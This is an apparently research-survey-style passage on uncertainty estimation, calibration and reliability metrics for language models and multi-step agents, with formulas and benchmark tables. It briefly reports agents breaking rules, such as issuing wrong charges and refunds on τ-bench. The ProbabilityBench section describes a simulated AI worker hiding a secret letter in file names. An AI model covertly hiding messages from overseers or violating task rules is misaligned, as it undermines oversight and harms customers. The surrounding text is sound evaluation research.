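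The paper explicitly exempts token entropy, ensembles of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on correctness labels from its criticism. The exemption doesn't cover probes trained to predict semantic entropy. Probes trained on correctness labels can learn that a pattern in the hidden state goes with wrong answers, even when the model repeats those answers. Tan and colleagues found that the AUROC of such probes on repeated errors ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 when they were trained and tested on the same dataset, and from 0.69 to 0.79 across datasets. So the criticism doesn't apply to these probes, but repeated errors are still harder for them to detect than other errors.

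Using labels only to recalibrate an agreement score doesn't solve the problem. It can lower the confidence of unanimous answers to match their accuracy, but they would all still have the same confidence.

Chen, Da and colleagues take up a further, philosophical objection. If a model has learned something false, a faithful measure of its beliefs should show high confidence, and the fault lies with the model. They accept this for research into what models believe, but argue that a safeguard is worthless if it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody presents a measure of belief as the probability that an answer is correct.

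The paper proposes making confident errors visible in tests by measuring how many errors a score catches while flagging fewer than one in a thousand correct answers. A score could still do fairly well on that test by catching only the most uncertain errors. Reporting repeated errors separately, as Tan and colleagues do, shows more directly how well a score catches them.

### Asking, rewording and checking

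When a question lacks a detail, a model can ask for it. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) presents ShaQ, a method that tries to find the words that need clarifying. A language model marks the ambiguous phrases in a question and writes possible interpretations of each. ShaQ then samples answers under every combination and measures how much each clarification reduces the entropy.

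The effect of clarifying one phrase can depend on which others are already clear, so ShaQ averages a phrase's effect over every order in which a user might clarify them. Suppose clarifying phrase A alone lowers the entropy by 0.5, phrase B alone by 0.3, and both together by 0.6. A contributes 0.5 if it is clarified first and 0.3 if it is clarified second, for an average of 0.4. B's average is 0.2, and the two averages add up to the 0.6 reduction from clarifying both.

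ShaQ detected ambiguous questions in AmbigQA with an AUROC of 0.658 using GPT-4, compared with 0.572 for semantic entropy. On AmbiEnt, a set of ambiguous sentences, it reached 0.777 with GPT-5.4 mini, and no other published method in the comparison exceeded 0.60. The benefit to users is less clear. In one test, a language model played the user and revised the most uncertain questions. With ShaQ's feedback, it changed 5.5 words per question, and the average entropy fell from 0.375 to 0.337. With feedback from semantic entropy, it changed 6.5 words, and the average fell to 0.342. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers became more accurate in this test.

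Clarification can't help with the fire triangle question, because the question is already clear. A system could instead accept any valid answer or ask the model for the whole list.

Asking a question in several ways should expose some repeated errors that ten identical prompts would miss. Simhi and colleagues used two different introductions to the questions, and most of the confident errors appeared under only one of them. For the Mistral chat model on TriviaQA, about 36% of all the confident errors appeared under both, and the overlap was usually smaller for other models. The researchers didn't test varying the prompt as a way to detect errors, and it is unlikely to help when the model has learned a false claim and repeats it however the user phrases the question. Changing the prompt doesn't solve the problem of ambiguity either. Iterative prompting checks whether a model changes its answer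 after seeing another one in the prompt, and Tomov and colleagues found it only slightly better than chance on MAQA*.

The evidence for comparing models is stronger, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the question and the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. Using Qwen2.5-14B as the second model raised the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's repeated TriviaQA errors from 0.792 to 0.847, and from 0.740 to 0.802 when the probes were trained on science questions. This takes much less computation than sampling from both models, because the second model only reads the answer once.

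Part of the gain may come from using a better model. On science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to at most 0.845, while adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. When the second model was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's hidden states. A company that can run a model of that size for every answer could also use it to answer the questions.

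Chen, Da and colleagues recommend checking individual claims against search engines, databases or, for logical claims, a program that verifies proofs. They report no results for this, but in an earlier test by Manakul and colleagues, a single Wikipedia paragraph confirmed accurate sentences better than 20 new samples from the model did. Outside evidence can contradict an error that the model repeats every time, if the system finds a reliable source that covers the claim.

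## 2026: what single-answer scores and overall reliability figures say about each other

Two systems with 80% accuracy can fail in different ways. Suppose system A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while system B always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Users of B can learn which tasks to avoid, but users of A can't, because A might fail on any task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that tests of AI agents should measure this difference. (Agents are systems in which a language model acts through tools such as web browsers and databases.) One of their measures is outcome consistency, which is high when a system nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at each task.

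### Three averages of the same probabilities

Let *p* be a system's chance of success on one task. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0, the outcome has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5. Outcome consistency is one minus the variance as a share of that maximum:

$$1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = 1 - 4p + 4p^2 = (2p-1)^2$$

The chance of succeeding in all of *k* independent attempts is *pᵏ*. Averaging over *T* tasks gives the three figures:

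$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} (2p_t-1)^2, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t^k$$

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| pass^2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| At least one success in five attempts | 0.9997 | 0.80 |

The averaging has to come last, because raising the overall accuracy of 0.8 to the fifth power gives 0.33 for both systems, which is far too low for B.

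Once the accuracy is known, consistency and pass^2 can each be calculated from the other, because consistency equals 1 − 4 × accuracy + 4 × pass^2. For A, consistency is 1 − 3.2 + 2.56 = 0.36.

Researchers have to estimate *p* from a few runs, which makes systems look more consistent than they are. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and put the observed success rate into the formula. On average, this turns a true consistency *C* into 0.2 + 0.8*C*, so A would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36, though the order of the systems stays the same. The bias in pass^k can be just as large. With five runs per task, raising the observed rates to the fifth power would give A an average pass^5 of 0.48 instead of 0.33.

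Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, recommend an unbiased estimate. For a task with *c* successes in *N* runs, it is the share of all groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

Four successes in five runs give 6/10, or 0.60, for *k* = 2, whereas squaring the observed rate gives 0.64.

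### Which errors a score can find

In system A, every question has the same chance of a right answer, so a question-level score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The best such score is 0.8 for every question, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Comparing several answers to the same question works much better. If A answers a question ten more times, the right answer has an outright majority about 97% of the time, so an answer that disagrees with the majority is probably wrong. The user could also take the majority answer, which would raise the accuracy from 80% to at least about 97%.

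If system B repeats the same wrong answer each time, its samples are unanimous on every question, so agreement can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) objects to treating agreement as confidence for this reason. A score that distinguished the questions B fails from the rest, perhaps from a probe trained on correctness labels, would find every error.

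Outcome consistency can't show whether agreement between B's answers will identify its failures. It counts repeated failures even when the answers differ, so B would also have a consistency of 1 if it gave a different wrong answer every time. In that case, semantic entropy would identify all of B's failures.

Accuracy and consistency together limit what a question-level score can achieve. At an accuracy of 0.8, the lowest possible consistency is 0.36, which occurs only when the system has the same chance of success on every question. The further consistency is above this minimum, the more the questions differ in their chance of success, and the more a question-level score could detect. At a consistency of 1, the answers to each question are either all right or all wrong, so an answer-specific score has no advantage over a perfect question-level one. Accuracy and consistency don't show how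 close any available score comes to these limits.

Scores from a single run are even less informative about consistency. For both A and B, a perfect answer-specific score would give 80% of the answers a confidence of 1 and the rest a confidence of 0. The average of these scores gives the right accuracy, but we can't tell from them whether a system fails at random or always fails on the same tasks.

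Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, work out the difference between predicting whether one answer is right and predicting *p*, the model's chance of answering the question correctly. If *sᵢ* is the confidence given for question *i*, the expected Brier score against single answers is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Brier}] = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-p_i)^2}_{\text{error in predicting } p} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{variation between answers}}$$

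Reporting a confidence of 0.8 for every question gives both systems a Brier score of 0.16. A's score comes entirely from variation between answers to the same question, since 0.8 is exactly right for each question, while B's comes entirely from error in predicting *p*. The variation term equals (1 − consistency)/4, so measured consistency can be used to calculate how much of the Brier score would remain even if the confidence for each question equalled *p*.

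The distinction matters for predicting what happens over several attempts. Yang and colleagues predicted the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts on a set of 500 mathematics problems. One predictor used only whether a single sampled answer was right. For the model Qwen3-8B, its mean squared error rose from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for 64. If a model solves a problem half the time but the sampled answer is wrong, this predictor predicts 64 failures in a row. A probe that used the model's hidden states before it answered had lower errors, 0.047 for one attempt and 0.013 for 64. The same problem would affect predictions of pass^k, because one right answer doesn't show that the next four will be right.

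### Why calibration needs a group

Suppose a model gives an answer a confidence of 0.8 and the answer is right. It could easily have been right if the true probability were 0.6 or 0.95 instead. Asking the model the same question many times would show how often it succeeds, but rechecking one finished answer gives the same result, right or wrong, every time.

A probability between 0 and 1 for a finished answer reflects limited information. It describes a group of answers that look alike to whoever assigns the score, and it can only be checked against a group. Even that check is rough, because if 100 independent answers each have a true probability of 0.8 of being correct, the number of correct answers will usually fall between 72 and 88.

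Whether confidence scores are calibrated can depend on which questions are grouped together. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) contrasts questions about the capitals of US states with requests for citations in an advanced field of mathematics. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the capitals and 65% of the citations, and a test has equal numbers of each. A confidence of 0.8 for every answer is perfectly calibrated overall, but 15 percentage points too low for capitals and 15 too high for citations.

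*Multicalibration* requires confidence to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, where groups can overlap. A question in Spanish about drug doses might belong to the groups for Spanish, medicine and numerical answers, and the scores have to be right on average in all three. This is more demanding than overall calibration, but it guarantees nothing for groups that aren't on the list.

Smaller groups bring the score closer to a probability for the individual case. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) points out that if each input has its own group, a multicalibrated score must equal the true probability for that input. But each group would then usually have only one labelled outcome, which isn't enough to verify a probability.

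### ProbabilityBench: cases with known probabilities

In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by inventing cases whose exact probabilities they can calculate. Their three simulations cover whether a journal or conference accepts a paper, whether a company defaults on its debts, and whether an AI worker hides a secret letter in a file name. The models read a short memo that leaves out some of the facts that determine the outcome.

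The file-name setting shows how the calculation works. Each file name contains 16 random letters. Half the time, the worker replaces the letter at a certain position with the secret one. Suppose the memo reveals only that the secret letter is one of eight, and the letter at that position is one of those eight. A worker who hides the letter always produces such a match, while a random letter does so 8 times in 26. The probability that the worker hid it is

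$$\frac{1}{1 + 8/26} = 0.765$$

The memo doesn't give the position, so the models have to work it out from example memos with known outcomes.

Dai and colleagues scored each reported probability *q* by its KL divergence from the true probability *p\**:

$$\text{KL} = p^*\log\frac{p^*}{q} + (1-p^*)\log\frac{1-p^*}{1-q}$$

If the true probability is 0.8, a reported probability of 0.6 gets a score of 0.09 nats and one of 0.99 gets 0.43. Unlike the Brier score, this score is zero when the reported probability equals the true one, even if the outcome is unpredictable.

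The comparison covered eight ordinary language models and eight "decision models", which return a probability directly instead of writing text. With 25 examples per case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence on paper acceptance, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two settings. Decision models were usually better value.

More examples sometimes made the probabilities worse. On paper acceptance, the divergence for GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with fifty. Ignoring the memos and always reporting the overall acceptance rate of 24% would score about 0.36, which is better than the model did with fifty examples. The decision model Jev improved from 0.248 to 0.203.

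ProbabilityBench also tests the usual ways of measuring calibration. Dai and colleagues estimated multicalibration error from observed outcomes by taking the largest gap, weighted by size, across about fifty groups and ten confidence bins. The true probabilities have zero error, but the estimate for them was positive at every sample size tested. This is because chance produces some gaps, and they can't cancel out when the measure takes the largest absolute gap. The estimates fell towards the correct values as the sample grew.

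ECE has the same bias because it also uses absolute gaps. If 100 independent answers each have a 0.8 probability of being correct and a confidence of 0.8, the measured ECE averages about 0.03, or about 0.10 with only ten answers. A small calibration error is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, and it would help to compare it with the error expected from chance alone.

Accuracy measured on observed outcomes can also be misleading. Dai and colleagues let a coding agent see the test answers while it wrote a program to predict defaults. One such program matched every observed outcome, but its expected accuracy under the exact probabilities was 96.1%, compared with 97.5% for the best possible rule.

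The benchmark tests whether a model can learn how a simulated setting works and report a sensible probability, but not whether it can identify its own wrong answers. The memos also follow fixed templates, which makes them tidier than real documents.

### Error bars on an average

An average also has an uncertainty of its own, which is different from the uncertainty of any one answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a system answers *n* independent questions once each and gets a share *s* right, the standard error is

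$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

For 80% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is 0.04, so a 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. With 10,000 questions, the interval shrinks to less than one percentage point either side of 80%. The larger sample makes the accuracy estimate more precise, but about one answer in five is still wrong.

Repeating each question helps only with some of this uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu divide the variance of the average into differences between tasks and variation between attempts at the same task. With *M* tasks and *N* attempts at each,

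$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{M}\left(\underbrace{\text{Var}(p)}_{\text{between tasks}} + \frac{1}{N}\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{within tasks}}\right)$$

All the variance is within tasks in system A and between tasks in system B. The table gives the standard errors for 100 tasks.

| Attempts per task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.040 |

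Repeating the same tasks adds no information about B, because B gets the same result on a given task every time. Only adding more tasks can narrow its error bar. The between-task term matters when the goal is to predict performance on new tasks. One attempt at each of those 100 tasks is enough to give B's exact accuracy on them.

Treating every attempt as a new task makes the average look far too precise. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 0.073, but pooling all 400 attempts gave 0.025. Treating related questions as independent causes a similar problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

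Lowering the sampling temperature makes answers more repeatable but doesn't necessarily make the average score more precise. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the between-task variance, which extra attempts at each question can't reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

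Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than comparing two separate averages, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. If their results are treated as separate samples, two models with around 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over many attempts reduces this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Across many tests, Wang found that variation between attempts usually contributed more to the uncertainty of such comparisons than the choice of questions did.

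Milletarì and Kundu's framework adds a level above tasks for scenarios such as retail or banking. They used it to compare a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on 507 business tasks in five scenarios. The average success rate rose by 3.9 points in retail and 14.5 in banking support, but the observed rate still fell on 28 of the 104 banking support tasks, though some of those drops may be due to chance. The chance of at least one success in five attempts didn't change significantly, while the chance of succeeding on all five (pass^5) improved more clearly. The training apparently made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

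### Estimating accuracy without labels

If confidence is calibrated, 90% of the answers with confidence 0.9 are right, and the same holds at every other level, so average confidence equals overall accuracy. A company could therefore estimate a system's accuracy on thousands of new questions without marking any answers. The error in this estimate can't exceed the expected calibration error (ECE) on those questions, because overconfidence in some answers and underconfidence in others cancel out in the average.

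Stated confidence often fails this test, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on Sánchez's financial documents. If system B repeated its wrong answers, estimating its accuracy from agreement between its answers would give 100% instead of 80%.

Even a well-calibrated score can misstate overall accuracy when the mix of questions changes. Suppose questions about citations rise from half of the total to 90%. Accuracy falls to 68%, but a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 still appears 80% accurate. A multicalibrated score would give answers about capitals 0.95 and answers about citations 0.65, so its average would also fall to 0.68. Another method, importance weighting, gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new questions.

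Both corrections assume that only the mix of questions has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that the chance of each outcome stays the same for any given input. This assumption fails for a question such as "Who is the prime minister?" after an election. The question is the same and the model may be just as confident, so nothing in the unlabelled data reveals that its answer is now wrong.

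Changes in difficulty can also go unnoticed. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used results on ordinary mathematics problems to predict performance on altered versions, adjusting for the differences it could observe. The predictions were too optimistic, especially when the altered problems required different reasoning rather than just changing surface details such as the numbers. Probes and other scores trained on labels also transfer poorly. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) attributes this to their learning which kinds of question are easy.

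Some methods stay better calibrated than others when the questions change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates confidence using agreement between a model's own answers instead of labels. When the test questions were in different languages from the calibration questions, the method's calibration error averaged 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. An accuracy estimate based on its average confidence would therefore be off by at most 8 percentage points on average. However, the method's statistical guarantee no longer holds when the language changes.

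For image classifiers, the choice of estimator can make a large difference to how well confidence scores predict overall accuracy. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), unadjusted confidence estimated accuracy with an average error of 15.1 points on a heart-imaging task with artificial shifts. The error was 3.2 points for a method that counts how many predictions exceed a confidence threshold chosen on labelled data. These results don't show whether the method would do as well on language models.

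Marking a small random sample of new answers by hand is a safer check than any of these estimates. For a system with 80% accuracy, 200 marked answers give a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, regardless of how the questions have changed. The same marks can be used to check whether the confidence scores are still calibrated on the new questions, at least on average.

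## 2026: uncertainty and reliability in agents that take many steps

To rebook a flight, an agent looks up the booking, searches for seats, asks the customer to confirm and changes the record. Each action builds on earlier ones, so a mistake at the start can spoil everything after it. Tool results give the model new information, which may expose a mistake or introduce another. Nobody can mark the whole run right or wrong until it ends, and by then the agent may have cancelled the wrong booking.

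### Ten steps at 95% each

Suppose each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the run. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to work out the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*, given a step accuracy of *p*:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

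At a step accuracy of 95%, the success rate drops to one half after about 13 steps. At 99%, it takes 69 steps, so raising step accuracy by four percentage points makes the feasible task about five times as long.

The same paper shows that real models break these assumptions. Their step accuracy changes during a task, and they sometimes correct themselves. *LEAD* (2026) reports that errors in long reasoning tasks concentrate on a few hard steps. For example, if nine steps in a ten-step task never fail and the other fails half the time, the average step accuracy is 95%, but only 50% of runs succeed.

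Dependence between steps can raise or lower the share of runs that succeed. If each of ten steps fails on 5% of tasks, 95% of runs succeed when every step fails on the same tasks, but only 50% succeed when each step fails on different ones. Recovery raises the success rate. If steps fail independently and the agent repairs half of its mistakes in time, the effective failure rate is 2.5% per step and about 78% of runs succeed.

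### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* distinguishes two kinds of calibration. Step-level calibration means that 95% of the steps with a confidence of 0.95 achieve their immediate goal. Trajectory-level calibration applies to the probability, estimated during the run, that the whole task will succeed. Of the runs with an estimate of 0.6 at step five, for example, 60% must eventually succeed. Estimates must match success rates in this way at every step and for every value.

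Confidence that is calibrated for each step isn't necessarily calibrated for the whole task. Suppose one coin toss per task decides whether each of an agent's two steps succeeds. One agent's steps both succeed on heads and both fail on tails. Another agent's first step succeeds only on heads, and its second only on tails. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for every step of both agents, and multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25 for the whole task. But the first agent completes half of its tasks, and the second completes none.

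For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both succeed is

$$P(\text{both}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. It is 1 for the first agent and −1 for the second. Step confidences contain no information about *ρ*.

Multiplication gives the right result if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds *given that all earlier steps succeeded*. For the second agent, that is 0.5 × 0 = 0. But an agent in the middle of a task can't be sure that its earlier steps succeeded, and researchers who estimate these chances from past runs have fewer error-free runs to use as tasks get longer.

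Redefining success could also remove the contradiction. If a step counted as successful only when the task could still be completed afterwards, the second agent's first step would always count as a failure. But applying that label requires knowing whether the run can still succeed, which is what the estimate is supposed to predict.

In practice, overconfidence in single steps can cause larger errors than dependence between steps. The survey's experiments include chains of four unrelated questions, for which the step confidences had calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20. Multiplying these confidences produced calibration errors of 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence shifted the product by 0.468 and dependence shifted it by 0.048.

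Dependence between mistakes matters more in longer tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an expert planner can tell whether each action takes the agent further from its goal. The researchers counted such actions as mistakes and gave agents up to 50 steps. For the open model Qwen3.5-9B, they multiplied the average accuracies at each step and predicted that 49% of runs would still be free of mistakes at step 20. The actual figure was 62%, because mistakes tended to occur in the same runs, partly because some games are harder than others. Among repeated runs of the same game, the correlation between mistakes was only 0.035, though it was larger under stricter definitions of a mistake.

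The ALFWorld runs also show that an agent can recover from a mistake and still fail. Qwen3.5-9B made its first mistake about a third of the way through, with an average stated confidence of 0.86 in that action. In about 60% of these runs it later got back to where it had been, but only 10% of them succeeded, probably because the detour used up too much of the step budget.

### Forecasts that drift during a run

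The same researchers asked agents at every step to estimate the chance that the whole task would succeed. On 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles, Qwen2.5-32B was 17 points too pessimistic at the first step and 32 points too optimistic at the sixth, though few runs reached the sixth step. Its calibration error over all steps together was 0.125, which doesn't show this shift from pessimism to optimism. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly (72% compared with 66%), but its calibration error was about twice as large, at 0.248.

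In ALFWorld, the researchers compared the forecasts with an estimate based only on the step number.

| Estimate of success | Qwen3.5-9B, ECE | Qwen3.5-9B, AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B, ECE | Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.293 |
| Stated, then recalibrated on other runs | 0.008 | 0.549 | <0.001 | 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.732 | 0.093 | 0.662 |
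| Step number only | 0.021 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

Successful runs end early, so a run that is still going at step 45 will probably fail. The step count was therefore a better predictor of the outcome than the agent's own forecasts. Llama's forecasts ranked runs worse than chance, and recalibration turned them into an almost constant estimate, so their near-zero calibration error does not show that they can distinguish successful runs from failures.

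This result doesn't hold for every task. On HotpotQA, most runs took about three steps, so the step number carried little information, and Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did. A fair test of any forecast should still use the step number as a baseline, but not the total number of steps, which nobody knows until the run is over.

### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents for their confidence only after each run had ended. Their study, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It uses two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, while τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's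 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where possible. The researchers divided reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | How they measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs agree in outcome, in the type and order of actions, and in cost | Outcomes varied in all models; agents repeated the types of action more reliably than their order |
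| Robustness | Accuracy after rewording the task, changing data formats or making tools fail at random | Most models coped well with faults and new formats; rewording still hurt some of them |
| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC and Brier score of the confidence stated after the run | Calibration improved; discrimination improved only on τ-bench |
| Safety | GPT-4o's judgement of which rules an agent broke and how badly | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench |

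Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination on GAIA did not, and in some of the newest models it got worse. The models' confidence now matches their overall success rate more closely, but it is no better at separating failed tasks from successful ones, so the improvement doesn't help a company decide which runs a person should check.

Even the improvement on τ-bench calls for some caution, because the paper's detailed plots show that rejecting the least confident runs raised accuracy there only with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and only modestly. Faulty labels can also distort predictability. When the researchers dropped the 24 faulty tasks, predictability improved more than any other dimension, because an agent looks overconfident when the answer key wrongly marks its correct work as a failure.

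The headline finding is that overall reliability rose much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Overall reliability is a plain average:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(\text{consistency} + \text{predictability} + \text{robustness})$$

Predictability here is one minus the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because, in an average, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look almost perfect.

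The formula accounts for some of the slow growth in overall reliability. Outcome consistency is one of three parts of consistency and makes up a ninth of the total, so doubling it from 0.36 to 0.72 would raise overall reliability by only 0.04. An agent that always states 50% confidence gets 0.75 for predictability without predicting anything. Robustness to faults and new formats was already near its maximum. But many of the separate metrics also improved only slightly, so averaging doesn't fully explain the slow growth. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the equal weights are a choice and that other uses may call for different ones. Consistency matters less, for example, in a brainstorming tool, which isn't much help if it gives the same ideas every time.

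Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and 26 tasks is a small sample. The researchers also used only one *scaffold* (the program that presents the tools to the model and carries out its actions) for each benchmark, and a different one could change the same model's results. They tested only stated confidence scores. They reasoned that most users of commercial models can't get any other kind.

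### Agreement between runs

Running an agent several times gives users another signal of its uncertainty. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions. The agents could search for documents, read them and give an answer.

On half of the questions, Mehta compared agreement across five runs with the confidence the model stated after each run. For detecting wrong answers, agreement had an AUROC of 0.651 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.734 with GPT-5 and 0.739 with Llama 3.1 70B. Stated confidence was close to chance, at 0.522, 0.547 and 0.481. Combining the two signals did no better than agreement alone.

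Mehta also simulated a system that runs the agent three times and replies only if all three answers match.

| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

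Declining to answer when the runs disagreed helped three of the four models, but taking the majority answer hardly helped. According to Mehta, an early wrong action commits an agent to a path that leads to the same wrong answer each time, so voting can't correct it. With Gemini, even unanimous answers were barely more accurate than single ones.

Repeated errors also limit how much declining to answer can help. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, an agent followed at most two different series of actions in ten runs and still got the majority answer wrong. Such cases made up 61% of Claude's errors. Some may be marking faults, since about 30% of these "wrong" answers on the hardest questions were correct answers in another form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

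Agreement between runs partly reflects how easy a question is. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between varied actions and wrong answers remained for three models but disappeared for Claude. The share of runs that agree is also not a calibrated probability, with calibration errors between 0.09 and 0.17.

### Single-answer scores adapted to whole runs

HotpotQA has short answers that are easy to compare. Runs of an agent that changes a booking are harder to compare, because two runs can end with similar messages after taking different actions, or take the same actions and describe them differently. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) adapted the usual uncertainty scores to such tasks. They tested five models on four sets of tasks that require calling tools over several turns, including airline, retail and telecom customer service.

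Each task has one main run and three more for comparison. One score measures the overlap between the sets of tools used in two runs. If one run looks up a booking, cancels it and issues a refund, and another looks it up and issues a refund, they share two of the three tools, so the overlap is 2/3. For another score, a separate language model reads two complete runs and judges whether they reached the same outcome. The agent can also judge its own finished run, through P(True) or a stated confidence.

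The table shows the resources each kind of score requires per task. The last column gives each kind's average AUROC across all combinations of model and task set, using the best score of that kind for each combination.

| Kind of score | Extra runs | Extra model calls | Average of the best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | 0 | 0 | 0.628 |
| The model's judgement of its own run | 0 | 1 | 0.691 |
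| Similarity of the actions | 3 | 0 | 0.705 |
| Similarity of the final messages | 3 | 6, to a small entailment model | 0.603 |
| A separate model's judgement that outcomes match | 3 | 3 | 0.686 |

Picking the best version of each kind of score after seeing the results favours kinds with more versions. Token probabilities had at least twelve versions and still came second to last. The judgement of matching outcomes had only one, which makes its result of 0.686 more impressive. Self-judgement needs no extra runs, but its performance was erratic. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on one task set and 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks, though the airline figures are rough because there were only 50 tasks.

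Unlike with single answers, using token probabilities for agents required a rule for combining the steps. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging the sequence probabilities of all the actions gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using the first action alone gave 0.23. No rule worked well in every case, so a developer would have to test the rule on labelled runs for each model and type of task. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) also finds that sequence probability and stated confidence are not enough to predict failures in long runs, because the signs of failure lie in how steps depend on one another.

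### What a warning costs and whether it comes in time

Three HotpotQA runs cost Mehta between $0.03 and $0.15 per question, and Bouchard and Chauhan's judge, which checks whether the runs' outcomes match, added $0.002 per task to the cost of the extra runs. Side effects are often a bigger obstacle than money. An agent can search the same documents ten times without harm, but repeating a run that sends an email or deletes a file repeats those effects. Comparing complete runs of such tasks therefore requires a simulated copy of the environment, and the comparison can give a warning before the agent acts for real only if all the simulated runs finish first.

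Comparing only the beginnings of runs is quicker but much less informative. In Mehta's data, agreement between runs on the second action predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60. When Bouchard and Chauhan held a run fixed and resampled only the next action, the best AUROC was 0.588.

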